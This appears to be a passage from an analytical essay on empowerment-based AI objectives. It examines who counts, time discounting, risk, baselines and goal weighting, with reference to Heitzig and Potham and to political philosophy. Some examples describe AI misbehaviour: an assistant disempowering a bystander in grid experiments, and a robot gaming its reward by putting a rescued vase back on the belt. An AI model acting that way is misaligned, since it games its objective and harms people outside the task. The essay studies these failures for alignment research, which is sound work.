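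A designer could change these results by dividing the total penalty by the number of people, which would make the third person count as neither a gain nor a loss. The designer could instead give each person a credit of 1/2 and subtract their penalty, so that anyone with more than one bit counts as a gain. Both methods rank policies exactly as the original formula does when the number of people stays the same, so testing an assistant on a fixed group could never reveal which version its designer had chosen.

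Every version has results that many people would reject:

- Adding up bits ranks 100 people with 1 bit each above ten people with 9 bits each.
- Under an average, adding someone with 9 bits to a group in which everyone has 10 counts as a loss, even if it costs the others nothing.
- Heitzig and Potham's rule would add one person with no choice at all (a penalty of 1) rather than nine people with eight options each (a total penalty of 1.125).

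Philosophers have found the same kind of problem when ranking populations by welfare. Eckersley, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes at length, describes theorems showing that no objective function can satisfy a certain set of attractive principles at once, because together they would require a cycle of situations, each better than the next. According to another passage quoted there, choosing among the principles comes down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". Measuring people's power would not help a designer make that choice.

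### Letting people vote on the list

Designers could leave the question of who counts to a vote only after deciding who may vote, and a second vote to settle that would need voters too. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory can't settle disputes about its own boundaries, and Robert Dahl agreed. As Baum points out, women in the United States and other countries first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

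People committed to voting can still disagree about who should vote. Arrhenius gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland. A traditional unionist might have wanted a vote across the whole United Kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone, while an Irish nationalist would have considered those boundaries arbitrary.

Arrhenius thinks the regress is avoidable. Democrats can work out who has a right to take part by argument, just as utilitarians work out what well-being is without holding a vote. This answers the logical puzzle, but informed people still disagree about the theory. Arrhenius accepts that reasonable people will disagree about what it means to be affected by a decision. A vote on that question should ideally include everyone, which is impossible in practice.

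Many theorists favour the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Dahl called it very likely the best general principle available, but worried that it opened Pandora's box. A friend from Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should be able to vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Robert Goodin argues that if the principle covered anyone whom any possible decision might affect, it would include everyone in every decision. In Bowman's collection, Goodin adds that electorates based on territory made sense when people mostly affected those who lived nearby, but that this is no longer true. Similarly, a list of everyone in the building might be good enough for a household robot, but an assistant that acts online can affect people anywhere.

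Whelan also objected that the principle would require different voters for every decision. This is a serious obstacle for elections but not for an aggregation rule, because the independence condition already removes the influence of anyone whose power a decision doesn't change. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that only agents can have a vote, although some beings with interests aren't agents. But people on the list don't have to take part in anything, so an assistant can count a baby's power even though the baby can't vote. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) rejects the all-affected principle as a general account of who should make decisions, but finds it more plausible as a guide to whose interests the decision-makers should consider. The list serves this second purpose, so the principle is more convincing here than in elections.

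Even so, designers would have to define "affected". Arrhenius proposes that people are affected if how well off they would be, by some suitable measure, depends on which of the available choices is made. Power could be this measure, but it would leave out anyone who becomes miserable without losing options.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a different objection with the example of a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her decision affects all of them, but nobody thinks they should get a vote. Arrhenius replies that people can have different kinds of influence, and that the woman should have a veto while the men may only try to persuade her. Heitzig and Potham's rule gives no one a veto, so an assistant that included all five people would weigh her power against the men's.

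The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone who has to obey a decision. Arrhenius points out that this may include nearly everyone, even though it seems to keep electorates close to their present size. South African law, for example, forbids anyone to steal in South Africa, so in a sense it binds people who have never been there. *Who Should Decide?* adds that being subject to a teacher's authority doesn't entitle pupils to help set the exam. The principle also fits assistants poorly. In the Disempower-Grid experiments, the assistant blocked the hallway with a box but gave the bystander no orders, so the principle would give the bystander no claim to be counted.

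*Who Should Decide?* concludes that no general principle works, because who should be included depends on the purpose of each practice and on what is feasible. Its author, an Italian who lived in Britain, had more at stake in the 2016 US presidential election than in the Brexit referendum, but felt more wronged at having no vote in the referendum. European citizens had moved to Britain on the understanding that their rights were secure, and letting long-term residents vote would have been easy. On this view, a hospital's AI assistant and a lawyer's could reasonably have different lists of people to include, and each list would need its own defence.

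### Families, peoples and states

Groups can often do things that none of their members can do alone. Suppose a safe opens only if Ana and Ben both turn their keys, and half of Ben's possible goals would lead him to turn his. Ana then has at most a 50% chance of opening it. With the recommended setting for reliability, the goal of opening the safe adds at most 0.25 to the sum from which the assistant calculates her power. The same limit applies to Ben if half of Ana's possible goals would lead her to turn her key. Together they can open the safe whenever they like, so the goal would add 1 to a similar sum for the pair.

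Heitzig and Potham's individualism condition leaves this extra power out of the aggregate. If an assistant replaced the shared safe with private chances that added as much to each person's power, the aggregate would stay the same, even though Ana and Ben could no longer do anything together that they couldn't do apart.

Under this condition, an assistant can still take into account what people want to achieve as a group. Speakers of a minority language might want it to survive, and the assistant would count each speaker's chance of achieving that. But it would treat this as one of each speaker's many goals, and would give no further weight to the community's ability to run its own schools or make its own laws. People who believe that nations have a right to govern themselves, apart from the rights of their citizens, would consider this a serious omission.

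A designer who measured the power of groups directly would have to weigh every possible group or choose the ones that matter. Ten people form 1,023 possible groups, counting each person as a group of one. Choosing among groups brings back the boundary problem, since unionists and nationalists in Northern Ireland disagree about which nation they belong to. Measuring group power could also reward groups for controlling their members. A state that can stop its citizens from leaving may be more powerful, even though each citizen has fewer options.

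### Whether value-based approaches avoid the problem

An assistant that follows people's values also needs a list of whose values to include. Baum calls this the question of standing, and argues that designers must answer it before the system starts to learn. They can't leave it to the AI, because any method the AI used to decide would already give standing to some people and not to others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter and soon became obscene. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly finds that methods for combining people's views seem unable to settle who has standing. The choice is easy to overlook because value alignment often combines people's views only implicitly, as Baum and Slavkovik note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*.

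Designers can't avoid the problem by choosing the values themselves, either. If they tell an AI to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, somebody still has to decide which beings are sentient and whether to count those who don't yet exist.

The best-known value-based proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a very advanced AI should do what people would agree on if they knew more and thought more clearly. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the people included as currently existing humans. It argues that including everybody is the obvious point of agreement, because Alice can't expect Carol and Dennis to accept an AI that follows only Alice's wishes. This is a good argument for including people who can object if designers leave them out, but a weaker one for including babies, animals and future people, who can't take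 part in any such agreement.

Empowerment is therefore not the only approach that needs a list, although leaving someone off the list can have different effects under different approaches. Arbital suggests that coherent extrapolated volition could protect animals even though they aren't on its list. If a few people care strongly about animals and most others gain little from hurting them, the few could decide the outcome. Animals left off an empowerment assistant's list have less protection, because the assistant never learns that anyone cares about them and the neutrality condition prevents it from giving their protection more weight than any other goal.

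Empowerment has an advantage for beings who can't explain what they value. To include babies or hens in a value-based system, a designer would have to guess what they would say, whereas an empowerment assistant could learn much of what it needs by observing what they can do. Empowerment also avoids a danger Baum raises, that including everybody's values means including those of people who want to harm others. An empowerment assistant that included a would-be murderer wouldn't adopt that person's aims, but it would still count the person's power as much as anyone else's.

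## How far ahead to look, and compared with what baseline

Most decisions affect how much power the people on the list have at many moments. Suppose an assistant manages Ana's workshop and could sell it or keep it. Selling (policy D) gives her 5 bits now, while the money lasts, and 1 bit in every later period. Keeping it (policy E) gives her 3 bits now and 2 in every later period. If the assistant adds up her bits, its choice depends on how many periods it counts.

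| Periods counted | Policy D (sell) | Policy E (keep) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | D |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | D |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | tie |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | E |
| 10 | 14 | 21 | E |

The assistant could count every period but give later ones less weight, instead of stopping after a fixed number. It would multiply power t periods from now by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The later periods then have a combined weight of γ/(1 − γ). Keeping the workshop lowers Ana's power by 2 bits now and raises it by 1 bit in each later period, so E scores higher when γ/(1 − γ) is more than 2, that is, when γ is above 2/3.

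### Why the facts don't fix the horizon

Two designers could agree on exactly how much power Ana would have in every period under both policies. But if one sets γ to 0.6 and the other sets it to 0.7, the first designer's assistant sells the workshop and the second designer's keeps it.

A good forecast already includes the risks that seem to favour a shorter horizon, such as Ana dying, the workshop burning down or distant predictions being wrong. For example, a 10% chance that Ana will be dead in some later period lowers her expected power in that period, so discounting for the same risk again would count it twice. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. That is a reason to accept an approximation, such as the three-step horizon in the Disempower-Grid experiments, but it doesn't mean that power matters less when it comes later.

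Economists have argued for nearly a century about how much weight to give future benefits. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, Frank Ramsey rejected giving later enjoyment less weight merely because it is later. In climate economics, William Nordhaus discounted future welfare by 1.5% a year, a rate chosen to fit how people actually save and invest, while Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Better climate data would not bring the two rates together. Leaving aside any further adjustment for economic growth, a benefit a century away keeps about 23% of its weight at Nordhaus's rate and 90% at Stern's.

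Heitzig and Potham settle part of the question with a condition they call *impatience*, which requires that moving power to an earlier time always counts as an improvement, so the discount factor must be below 1. When the future has no end, there is a mathematical reason to discount, because undiscounted totals can be infinite and then can't be compared. That reason doesn't apply to their derivation, which assumes a world that ends after finitely many steps. Someone who agreed with Ramsey could reject impatience and keep the rest of the theory.

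### Four settings for time and risk

Heitzig and Potham's objective has two discount factors and two further settings. They first combine aggregate power P at different times into a figure for one possible future,

T = −log₂ (sum of γ_r^t × 2^(−ηP) over all steps t from now on),

and then combine the possible futures into long-term power,

L = −log₂ (expected value of 2^(−ρT)).

| Setting | What a higher value does |
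|---|---|
| γ_h, the person's discount factor | Gives more credit for goals that take a long time to attain |
| γ_r, the assistant's discount factor | Gives more weight to power that people will have later |
| η (eta), aversion to uneven power over time | Favours steady power over peaks and troughs |
| ρ (rho), aversion to uncertainty | Favours safe prospects over gambles |

The person's discount factor, γ_h, lowers their goal-attainment capability for goals that take longer to reach, while the assistant's, γ_r, lowers the weight it gives to people's power further in the future. If Jill is certain to qualify as an engineer after 100 steps, her capability for that goal is 0.37 when γ_h is 0.99 and almost zero when it is 0.9. An assistant with a high γ_r and a low γ_h would look after people's power far into the future, but would count only what they could do quickly at that point.

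How far ahead either discount factor reaches in real time depends on how long the designer makes each step. At 0.99 per step, the weight falls by half after 69 steps, which could be 69 minutes or 69 years. Heitzig and Potham set both factors to 0.99 in their 2025 simulation to make the assistant farsighted on a small grid. The same value would make an assistant that plans in one-second steps very short-sighted.

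The setting η affects the same decisions as the discount factor. When Ana is the only person on the list and both ξ and η are 1, the penalty is 1/2 for a period in which she has 1 bit and 1/4 for a period in which she has 2 bits. Selling the workshop leaves her with the larger penalty in every later period, so the assistant keeps it whenever γ_r is above about 0.27, instead of 2/3. A designer who chooses a discount factor of 0.5 would get opposite decisions from the two rules.

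Heitzig and Potham state that their conditions for combining times leave three kinds of formula:

- a discounted sum of bits, which is neutral about unevenness,
- a formula with η below zero, which prefers peaks and troughs, and
- the formula above, with η greater than zero.

They choose the last because they want the assistant to have an incentive to even out power over time. One of their conditions already seems to require this choice. Under that condition, adding a final moment at which everybody has unlimited power must change nothing, but such a moment would make either of the other two totals infinite. Anyone who accepts the condition also accepts an aversion to inequality, as with the similar condition for combining people.

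Their conditions for combining uncertain futures include nothing like this, so the choice there is open. For example, suppose an operation will leave Ben with either 4 bits of power or none, each with probability one half. The table shows how much guaranteed power each formula treats as being as good as this gamble (for a single person and a single period, with ξ and η at 1).

| Formula | Certain power ranked equal to the gamble |
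|---|---|
| ρ = −1 | 3.1 bits |
| Plain average of bits | 2 bits |
| ρ = 1 | 0.9 bits |
| ρ = 2 | 0.5 bits |

Heitzig and Potham choose a positive ρ because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. With ρ at 1, it would rather leave Ben with two certain options than give him an even chance of 16. Many patients would choose the operation and others would refuse it, but the assistant applies the same attitude to risk to all of them. Setting ρ to 1 is also practical, because no other value lets the assistant calculate long-term power one step at a time, working back from the future. This helps the engineer, but it has nothing to do with how much risk Ben should take.

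### Taking turns or staying on top

Combining power across people and across time also requires choosing which to do first, and that choice can change the result. For example, two arrangements might each last two periods. In the first, Ana and Ben take turns, so each has 4 bits of power in one period and 0 in the other. In the second, Ana has 4 bits in both periods and Ben has none.

Heitzig and Potham combine power across people before combining it over time. At every moment in both arrangements, one person has 4 bits and the other has none, so aggregate power is always the same. No setting for η, ρ or the discount factors can therefore make the two arrangements score differently.

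An appendix to their 2026 paper gives the alternative, which first calculates each person's power across the rest of their life and then combines the results for different people. With η and ρ set to 1 and no discounting, a period with 4 bits has a penalty of 1/16 and a period with none has a penalty of 1. If Ana and Ben take turns, each person's total penalty is 1.0625. If Ana has the 4 bits in both periods, her total is 0.125 and Ben's is 2. With ξ set to 2, the assistant squares these totals before adding them.

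| Order and inequality aversion | Taking turns | Ana always on top |
|---|---|---|
| People first, any ξ | equal | equal |
| Lifetimes first, ξ = 2 | −1.17 | −2.01 |
| Lifetimes first, ξ = 1 | −1.09 | −1.09 |

At ξ = 1, the assistant adds up the same four penalties in a different order, so it can't tell that two of the bad periods belong to the same person. At ξ = 2, it can, and taking turns scores 0.83 bits higher. Most people would agree that permanent subordination is worse than taking turns, which is a strong argument against combining people first.

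The same omission explains a preference in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper. In one case, two people both have 1 bit of power today and 2 tomorrow. In the other, one has 1 and then 2, while the other has 2 and then 1. Each person gets one period at 1 bit and one at 2 in both cases, but Heitzig and Potham want the assistant to prefer the second because the group's power is steadier over time, even though neither person's own power is. Under their formula, with their simulation's settings, the total penalty is 1.462 in the first case and 1.450 in the second.

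Heitzig and Potham say their reasons for combining people first are mostly pragmatic. This order gives a figure for humanity's power at a given moment, which helps when comparing generations or comparing people's power with that of AI systems. The figure can also serve as the reward when training an assistant by trial and error, and as part of a limit on an assistant that otherwise serves one person. Finally, they point out that growth and climate economists usually work in this order, but note that philosophers of welfare tend to prefer the other. These reasons don't support the view that Ben is no worse off when his turn never comes.

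Combining lifetimes first counts only power from the present onwards, so after Ana has had her turn, giving her the last period as well scores the same as giving it to Ben. To keep to the rota, the assistant would have to commit to it in advance. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that each person's discount factor could reflect their life expectancy. Suppose a young person and an old person both have 3 bits in every period, but the young person's factor is 0.99 and the old person's is 0.9. The old person's penalties then add up to a tenth of the young person's, so the old person appears about 3.3 bits more powerful. With ξ at 2, a small gain today would count ten times as much for the young person, although both can do the same things. Dividing each total by the weight of the periods it covers would remove this effect, but then a short life would no longer count as a disadvantage.

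### People who want to use up their options

The copilot that hovered instead of landing kept the pilot's options open against the pilot's wishes. One reply is that hovering looks good only over a short horizon. Say the pilot has 3 bits of empowerment per step in the air and would have 1 bit per step on the ground, and the fuel lasts ten steps. If the aircraft hovers until it crashes, the total stops at 30 bits. Landing at once gives a higher total over any span longer than 30 steps, so a farsighted copilot won't let the aircraft crash.

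But hovering until the fuel is nearly gone and then landing is an even better plan by this measure. A longer horizon makes the copilot land eventually, but still gives it no reason to land when the pilot wants to.

Measuring power by goals helps more. If a copilot never let anyone land, the pilot couldn't achieve the goal of landing at any of the sites, and so would have very little power even while hovering. Heitzig and Potham make this argument about irreversible commands in general. Their assistant may ask for confirmation first, partly because the order could be a mistake and partly because waiting keeps the person's choice open longer, but it eventually obeys.

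How often the assistant asks before obeying depends on the discount factors. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and the assistant considers only the person's immediate power. If γ_h is 0.99, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay. If γ_h is 0.9, delay reduces capability so much that the assistant obeys straight away. Their 2025 version adds that the assistant asks more often when it gives more weight to later power. A farsighted assistant would therefore be slower to let people do things they can't undo.

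This might be welcome when someone is about to delete their files, but less so when they are about to marry. People who marry give up some options on purpose, and they may want leaving to be difficult. An assistant could count being bound to each other as one of their goals, but it would weigh that one goal against all the goals that marriage makes harder to attain.

Refusing life extension is the hardest case, because nothing comes afterwards to make up for the loss. Suppose a person who accepted would have 3 bits of empowerment in every period, and an assistant adds these up with a discount factor. Refusing then loses 30 bits if the factor is 0.9, 300 if it is 0.99 and 3,000 if it is 0.999. A designer can make the loss outweigh whatever the person gains by dying when they choose to, just by raising the factor.

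Critics can fairly object that a long horizon serves a person's distant future self at the expense of their present self. With a discount factor of 0.99, the present period has only 1% of the total weight, so the person making the request counts for far less than their later selves. Such an assistant would always favour people saving their money over spending it.

Defenders reply that the future self is the same person, can't speak up now, and will have to live with the result. They add that a short horizon isn't neutral either, since it helps people take on debts they will spend decades repaying. They also argue that many wishes to give up everything are temporary, and that a person in despair may later be glad someone slowed them down.

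These replies work well for debt and despair, but much less well for a lucid 90-year-old who has refused another operation for years. A designer could let people set their own discount factors, to respect the differences between the spender and the saver. But a child might choose badly, and one person's discount factor doesn't determine how to weigh that person's later power against somebody else's needs today. The designer could also tell the assistant to obey any informed and lasting request to give up options. For choices that mostly affect the person making them, this seems better than any fixed horizon. But the assistant would then have to find out what the person wants, and the designer would have to decide when a request is informed enough to override the measure.

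### Gains and losses compared with what

An assistant that only ranks policies doesn't need a baseline, but a designer needs a baseline to say that an assistant has disempowered somebody, or to forbid it from doing so. The simplest rule forbidding disempowerment is that nobody may end up with less power than at the baseline.

In the example of policies A, B and C, suppose Ana has the only key to a building that Ben also needs. Today she has 32 options and he has one. Without an assistant, her lease would soon end, leaving her with 16 options and him with four. An assistant that acted at random would keep passing the key between them, leaving each with six.

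| Baseline | Ana's and Ben's options | Only policy that leaves neither of them worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 32 and 1 | A |
| No assistant | 16 and 4 | B |
| Random assistant | 6 and 6 | C |

Even if everyone agrees on these figures and on the rule against making anybody worse off, the outcome depends on the baseline. Using today's level as the baseline protects what Ana has now, including anything she took unfairly. The other two baselines protect Ben's claim to a share he doesn't yet have.

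The choice of baseline also determines whether failing to help counts as harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls its baseline "no assistance", but the experiments used an assistant that chose its moves at random. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant learns to leave the box alone, because the user's goal never appears there. The random assistant sometimes moves the box, so the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant, which the paper describes as disempowerment by omission. If the baseline had been no assistant at all, the bystander would have lost nothing. The reported rates of disempowerment might therefore be quite different with another baseline.

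Researchers who try to stop AI systems from causing side effects have met the same problem. They penalise a system for changing the world, so they have to choose a baseline to compare the world with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) distinguishes three: the starting state, the state the world would be in if the system had never acted, and the state it would be in if the system had skipped only its latest action.

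All three baselines can lead to bad behaviour. Comparing the world with its starting state gives a system a reason to stop people from changing things, and *Low impact agency* (2023) rejects this baseline because the result would be stagnation. If an assistant used it to measure power, it could obstruct Ben's training because he might later compete with Ana for work. Comparing the world with one in which the system never acted can lead it to undo its own work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting the reward the robot puts it back on the belt.

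Skipping only the latest action removes this incentive, but it also removes some good ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shops, which lets in wind that could knock over a vase. Under this baseline, the robot incurs the penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Doing nothing can also be disastrous, as when a system is driving a car on a motorway. The more helpless people would be if an assistant they rely on stopped, the lower the baseline falls, and the more the assistant may take from them while still leaving them better off than if it did nothing. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the assistant assume that it might break down at any step, which would give it a reason to keep people from becoming so dependent.

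Heitzig and Potham also propose a rule that uses today's aggregate power as its baseline. An assistant could serve one person, or pursue some other aim, as long as it takes only actions for which the expected discounted total of future penalties is no higher than it would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever (taking ρ as 1). This is a promising way to combine ordinary assistance with protection for everyone else, because the person being served can use up their own options within the limit.

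But the limit applies to the aggregate, so it doesn't protect any particular person. With ξ and η at 1, today's penalty under policy A is 1.031, nearly all of it from Ben. Leaving Ana and Ben with two options each would give a penalty of 1, so the rule would allow an assistant to reduce Ana's options from 32 to two. Starting from policy B, the rule would forbid a move to C when ξ is 1 but allow it when ξ is 2.

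The rule also allows temporary losses, and the discount factor, γ_r, determines how long they can last. Suppose two people have eight options each, and an assistant could give them 16 each after a period in which they have no choice at all. The rule permits this period to last up to six steps when γ_r is 0.99, and up to 68 when it is 0.999. A designer who raised the factor to protect later generations would also allow longer losses now.

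Once the sacrifice has begun, the baseline moves to the current level of power, so the rule would permit the assistant to abandon the plan and leave both people as they are. A fixed baseline, such as long-term power on the day the assistant started work, would prevent this. Heitzig and Potham mention that option but warn that it might be impossible to satisfy. After an earthquake, for example, an assistant may be unable to restore what people had before, in which case the rule would forbid every available action and give no guidance about which one to take.

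## Whether the remaining choices are narrower than choosing values

Supporters of empowerment can accept that a designer has to decide which options count, who is included, how much weight each person gets and how far ahead to look. They can still argue that these decisions are much narrower than deciding what is good for people. "Narrower" could mean that the designer makes fewer decisions, that the decisions have less effect on what the assistant does, or that people disagree about them less. An approach can be narrower in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, it might leave the designer only one number to choose, but that number might change everything the assistant does, or it might require a thousand small settings that nobody cares about.

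### Counting the decisions

Heitzig and Potham describe six numbers in their objective as normative: the reliability preference ζ, the inequality aversion ξ, the two discount factors, the aversion to uneven power η and the aversion to uncertainty ρ. A seventh number, β_r, sets how strictly the assistant follows its own ranking. The designer also has to supply a goal set, a list of people, a world model and a model of how people behave, which brings the total to eleven items.

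The choice of β_r matters because it sets how strongly the assistant favours higher-scoring actions. If one action scores one bit higher than another, the assistant is 2^β_r times as likely to take it. Suppose the assistant makes a single choice between policies A, B and C, with ξ, η and ρ all at 1. When β_r is 1, it chooses A about 14% of the time, even though it ranks A last. When β_r is 10, it almost never chooses A, and it picks B about twice as often as C. This randomness guards against errors in the measure of power, so the right value of β_r depends partly on how far the designer can trust that measure, which testing could help to establish.

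A list of eleven items is short compared with a handwritten reward function. In a world with 1,000 states, a designer might need 1,000 numbers to describe what one person values, while Heitzig and Potham's objective would still need seven. An assistant that plans ahead needs a world model under either approach.

But the number of choices depends on what we count as one choice. A goal is a set of states, so a world with only ten states has 1,024 possible goals, and the designer has to include or exclude each one. Heitzig and Potham's derivation also uses 36 named conditions, and a critic could reject any of them. Yet a complete theory of value can be very short. "Maximise the total amount of pleasure" leaves a designer with fewer numbers to set than empowerment does, but most people would find it far more objectionable. The case for empowerment therefore has to rest on how much the choices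 matter and how much people disagree about them.

### What every level of inequality aversion agrees on

The example of Ana and Ben offers some support for that case. Policy A leaves them with 32 options and one, policy B with 16 and four, and policy C with six each. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, A loses to B at every positive level of inequality aversion. If we write x for 2^−ξ, A's total penalty is higher than B's by

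(1 − x)(1 + x − x⁴),

which is above zero whenever ξ is. A also loses to C at every positive ξ. Designers who accept the rule can therefore disagree only about B and C, however strongly they feel about inequality.

With two people, this kind of agreement is simple to test. One policy beats another at every positive ξ if it gives at least as many bits in total and at least as many to whoever has least, with at least one of these amounts strictly higher. B passes this test against A because it gives 6 bits in total rather than 5, and gives the worse-off person 2 bits rather than none. The same test works for any rule that scores each person's bits on a curve that rises ever more slowly and then adds the scores, so a designer could replace Heitzig and Potham's penalties with many other formulas and still reject A.

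The economist Amartya Sen uses agreement in a similar way to compare menus of options. As Foster explains, Sen ranks one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good, its second-best option is at least as good, and so on. If each menu is better at some position in this comparison, Sen leaves them unranked. Applied to fairness, the method would keep only those rankings that hold under all the acceptable weights. The designer would have to decide which weights are acceptable, but wouldn't have to choose among them.

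The drawback is that some comparisons have no answer. Foster finds that Sen's method leaves about 15% of pairs unranked for menus drawn from five options. We can make a similar estimate for levels of inequality aversion. If we draw two people's bits at random from the same range under two policies, every positive ξ ranks the policies the same way in five cases out of six. This probably overstates how often the method would help, since an assistant is most likely to need a fairness rule when one person's gain is another's loss.

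An assistant also has to do something when the method gives no answer. It could keep the current policy unless every acceptable weight favours a change. Starting from policy A, it could then move to B or to C, because both improve on A at every positive ξ. But after moving to either, it could never switch to the other. Whether Ana ended up with 16 options or six would depend on which change the assistant considered first.

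Agreement also depends on the anonymity condition. If the designer may give Ana's penalty more weight than Ben's, policy A can win again. This happens when her penalty counts more than 24 times as much as his if ξ is 1, or more than 320 times as much if ξ is 2. These ratios are extreme, so a modest preference for the user would still exclude A. But an assistant that serves only its user gives Ben no weight at all, which goes beyond any such ratio. If weights of every size are acceptable, the assistant can rank one policy above another only when nobody is worse off. For ten people with randomly drawn bits, that is true of only one pair of policies in 512.

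A designer could even make the assistant choose A again without violating anonymity. If the goal set recorded the time of each of Ben's activities to the nearest half-hour, and he could choose any half-hour of the day, each of his options would count as 48, and the assistant would choose A with ξ at 1. Agreement about fairness is therefore useful only after the designers have agreed on the goal set.

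Unlike many disputes about values, disputes about numbers allow compromise. If one group wants ξ to be 1 and another wants it to be 2, they can settle on 1.5, but there is no obvious midpoint between two religions' accounts of a good life. In our example, a ξ of 1.5 leads to policy C, so the first group loses that decision completely. Over many decisions, though, each group would get its way some of the time.

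### When some goals count more than others

The main argument against narrowness concerns the assumption that every goal counts equally. Heitzig and Potham's formula for individual power adds up a person's capability for each goal. If we let the goals have different weights, it becomes

I = log₂ (sum of w × C^ζ over all the person's possible goals),

where w is the weight of each goal. Now put all the weight on one goal. The sum has only one term left, so the assistant ranks policies by how well the person could attain that goal. An assistant that was supposed to widen Ben's choices would instead help him become a doctor, or keep him sober, or get him to church on Sundays, depending on which goal the designer had picked. Choosing a goal for someone is therefore a special case of measuring their empowerment.

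Economists have also found that counting options and satisfying a known preference are extreme cases of one method. The method, which Foster credits to Kenneth Arrow, gives each possible preference a probability. It can reduce to counting options when every preference is equally likely, while only the best option by a given preference matters when that preference has a probability of 1.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a designer could use the middle of this scale. The assistant would start out ignorant of people's goals, update its beliefs as it watched people, and weight each goal by how likely the person was to have it. By adjusting how fast the assistant learns and forgets, the designer could make it more like one that empowers people or more like one that helps them get what they seem to want.

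For example, an assistant might be able either to secure Jill a teaching job or to give her an 80% chance of success in whichever career she chose, teaching or engineering. If p is the probability that she wants to teach and ζ is 2, securing the teaching job scores p and keeping both careers open scores 0.64. An assistant with no idea what she wants sets p to 0.5 and keeps both open. Once it is more than 64% confident that she wants to teach, it secures the teaching job instead. How soon it reaches that point depends on the learning rate the designer chose.

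This argument proves less than it may seem to. Weighted voting includes dictatorship as a special case, since one voter could have all the weight, but that doesn't make giving everyone one vote a kind of dictatorship. Similarly, a designer who gives every goal equal weight isn't choosing Jill's career for her. The source of unequal weights also matters, because they reflect Jill's values if the assistant learns them by watching her and the designer's if the designer sets them.

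But goals are harder to count than voters, and equal weights avoid a value judgement only if one way of listing the goals is clearly better than the others. Heitzig and Potham propose making each possible state of the world a goal. This would at least prevent a designer from picking goals by hand, and they point out that it also simplifies the calculations. Yet they define a goal as any set of states, so giving every set equal weight seems just as principled. Someone who wants to be outdoors, for instance, has a goal that many different states would satisfy.

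The two lists can lead to different choices. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 32 conceivable outcomes, and each policy makes some of these available. If each outcome is a goal, each available outcome satisfies one goal. If every set of outcomes is a goal, one available outcome satisfies half the goals, because half of all the sets contain it. Four available outcomes satisfy 94% of the goals and six satisfy 98%, so further options make very little difference. The table gives the total penalties with ξ at 1. The second row uses a different scale, which doesn't affect the ranking.

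| Goals with equal weight | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each outcome | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.33 | B |
| Every set of outcomes | 3.00 | 2.07 | 2.03 | C |

Both lists give all their goals equal weight, and neither includes a judgement about what is good for Ana or Ben. They differ in whether the typical goal is very specific, which makes a long menu useful, or broad enough that a few options can satisfy it. Research into people's goals could help a designer decide which list is more realistic. But a designer who used that research would no longer be giving every possible goal equal weight just because it was possible.

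### Hart's objection to measuring liberty

Political philosophers had a similar dispute about liberty in the 1970s. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) proposed that everyone should have an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties, and that a society may limit liberty only for the sake of liberty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that when liberties conflict, we usually can't decide between them by asking which arrangement provides more liberty. Rules of order in a debate, for example, stop people from speaking whenever they like. Hart thought such rules are justified because being able to make an argument and be heard is more valuable than being able to interrupt, not because they increase the amount of liberty.

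Heitzig and Potham's measure partly answers this objection. When everyone talks at once, nobody achieves the goal of being heard, so rules of order can raise people's power even though they forbid some actions. But drowning out an opponent is also a possible goal, and the rules make it harder to achieve. With equal weights, the two goals count the same, whereas Hart's point was that we approve of the rules because we think being heard matters more.

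Hart also questioned whether only liberty can justify limits on liberty. *On the Relationship Between Freedom and Justice* (Liedtke, 2025) describes his examples, which include laws against libel and gross invasions of privacy, and limits on car use to protect the environment. Most people accept these laws because they prevent harm or protect something pleasant, whether or not they increase anyone's liberty. An assistant that maximises people's power has no such reasons. It could support a libel law if a newspaper's lies would get Ben fired, since he would then have fewer options. But it would have no reason to object if the newspaper published his medical records and he could still do everything he did before.

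Rawls accepted much of this criticism in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981). He agreed that looking for the greatest extent of liberty works only in the simplest and least important cases, and replaced "the most extensive total system" of liberties with "a fully adequate scheme". The revised principle protects a list of liberties that includes freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, political liberties, freedom of association and the integrity of the person, and gives no priority to liberty in general.

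Rawls judged how much a particular liberty matters by how far people need it to exercise two abilities: understanding and acting on principles of justice, and forming, revising and pursuing an idea of a good life. By this standard, speech that criticises the government matters a great deal, while libel against a private person doesn't matter at all.

Rawls also denied that a just society should maximise the use of these abilities. It would be absurd, for example, to try to maximise the number of times people affirm their idea of a good life. And people have other aims and loyalties, without which just institutions would have no point.

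In terms of the formula for power, Rawls gave some goals much more weight than others and said openly that this depends on a liberal view of what people are like. He also advised keeping the list of basic liberties short, because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential ones and bringing back conflicts that the theory can't settle. A goal set that contains every state of the world is the opposite of a short list. With such a goal set, the measure might record a gain if an assistant made it harder for people to criticise the government but easier to choose between kinds of furniture.

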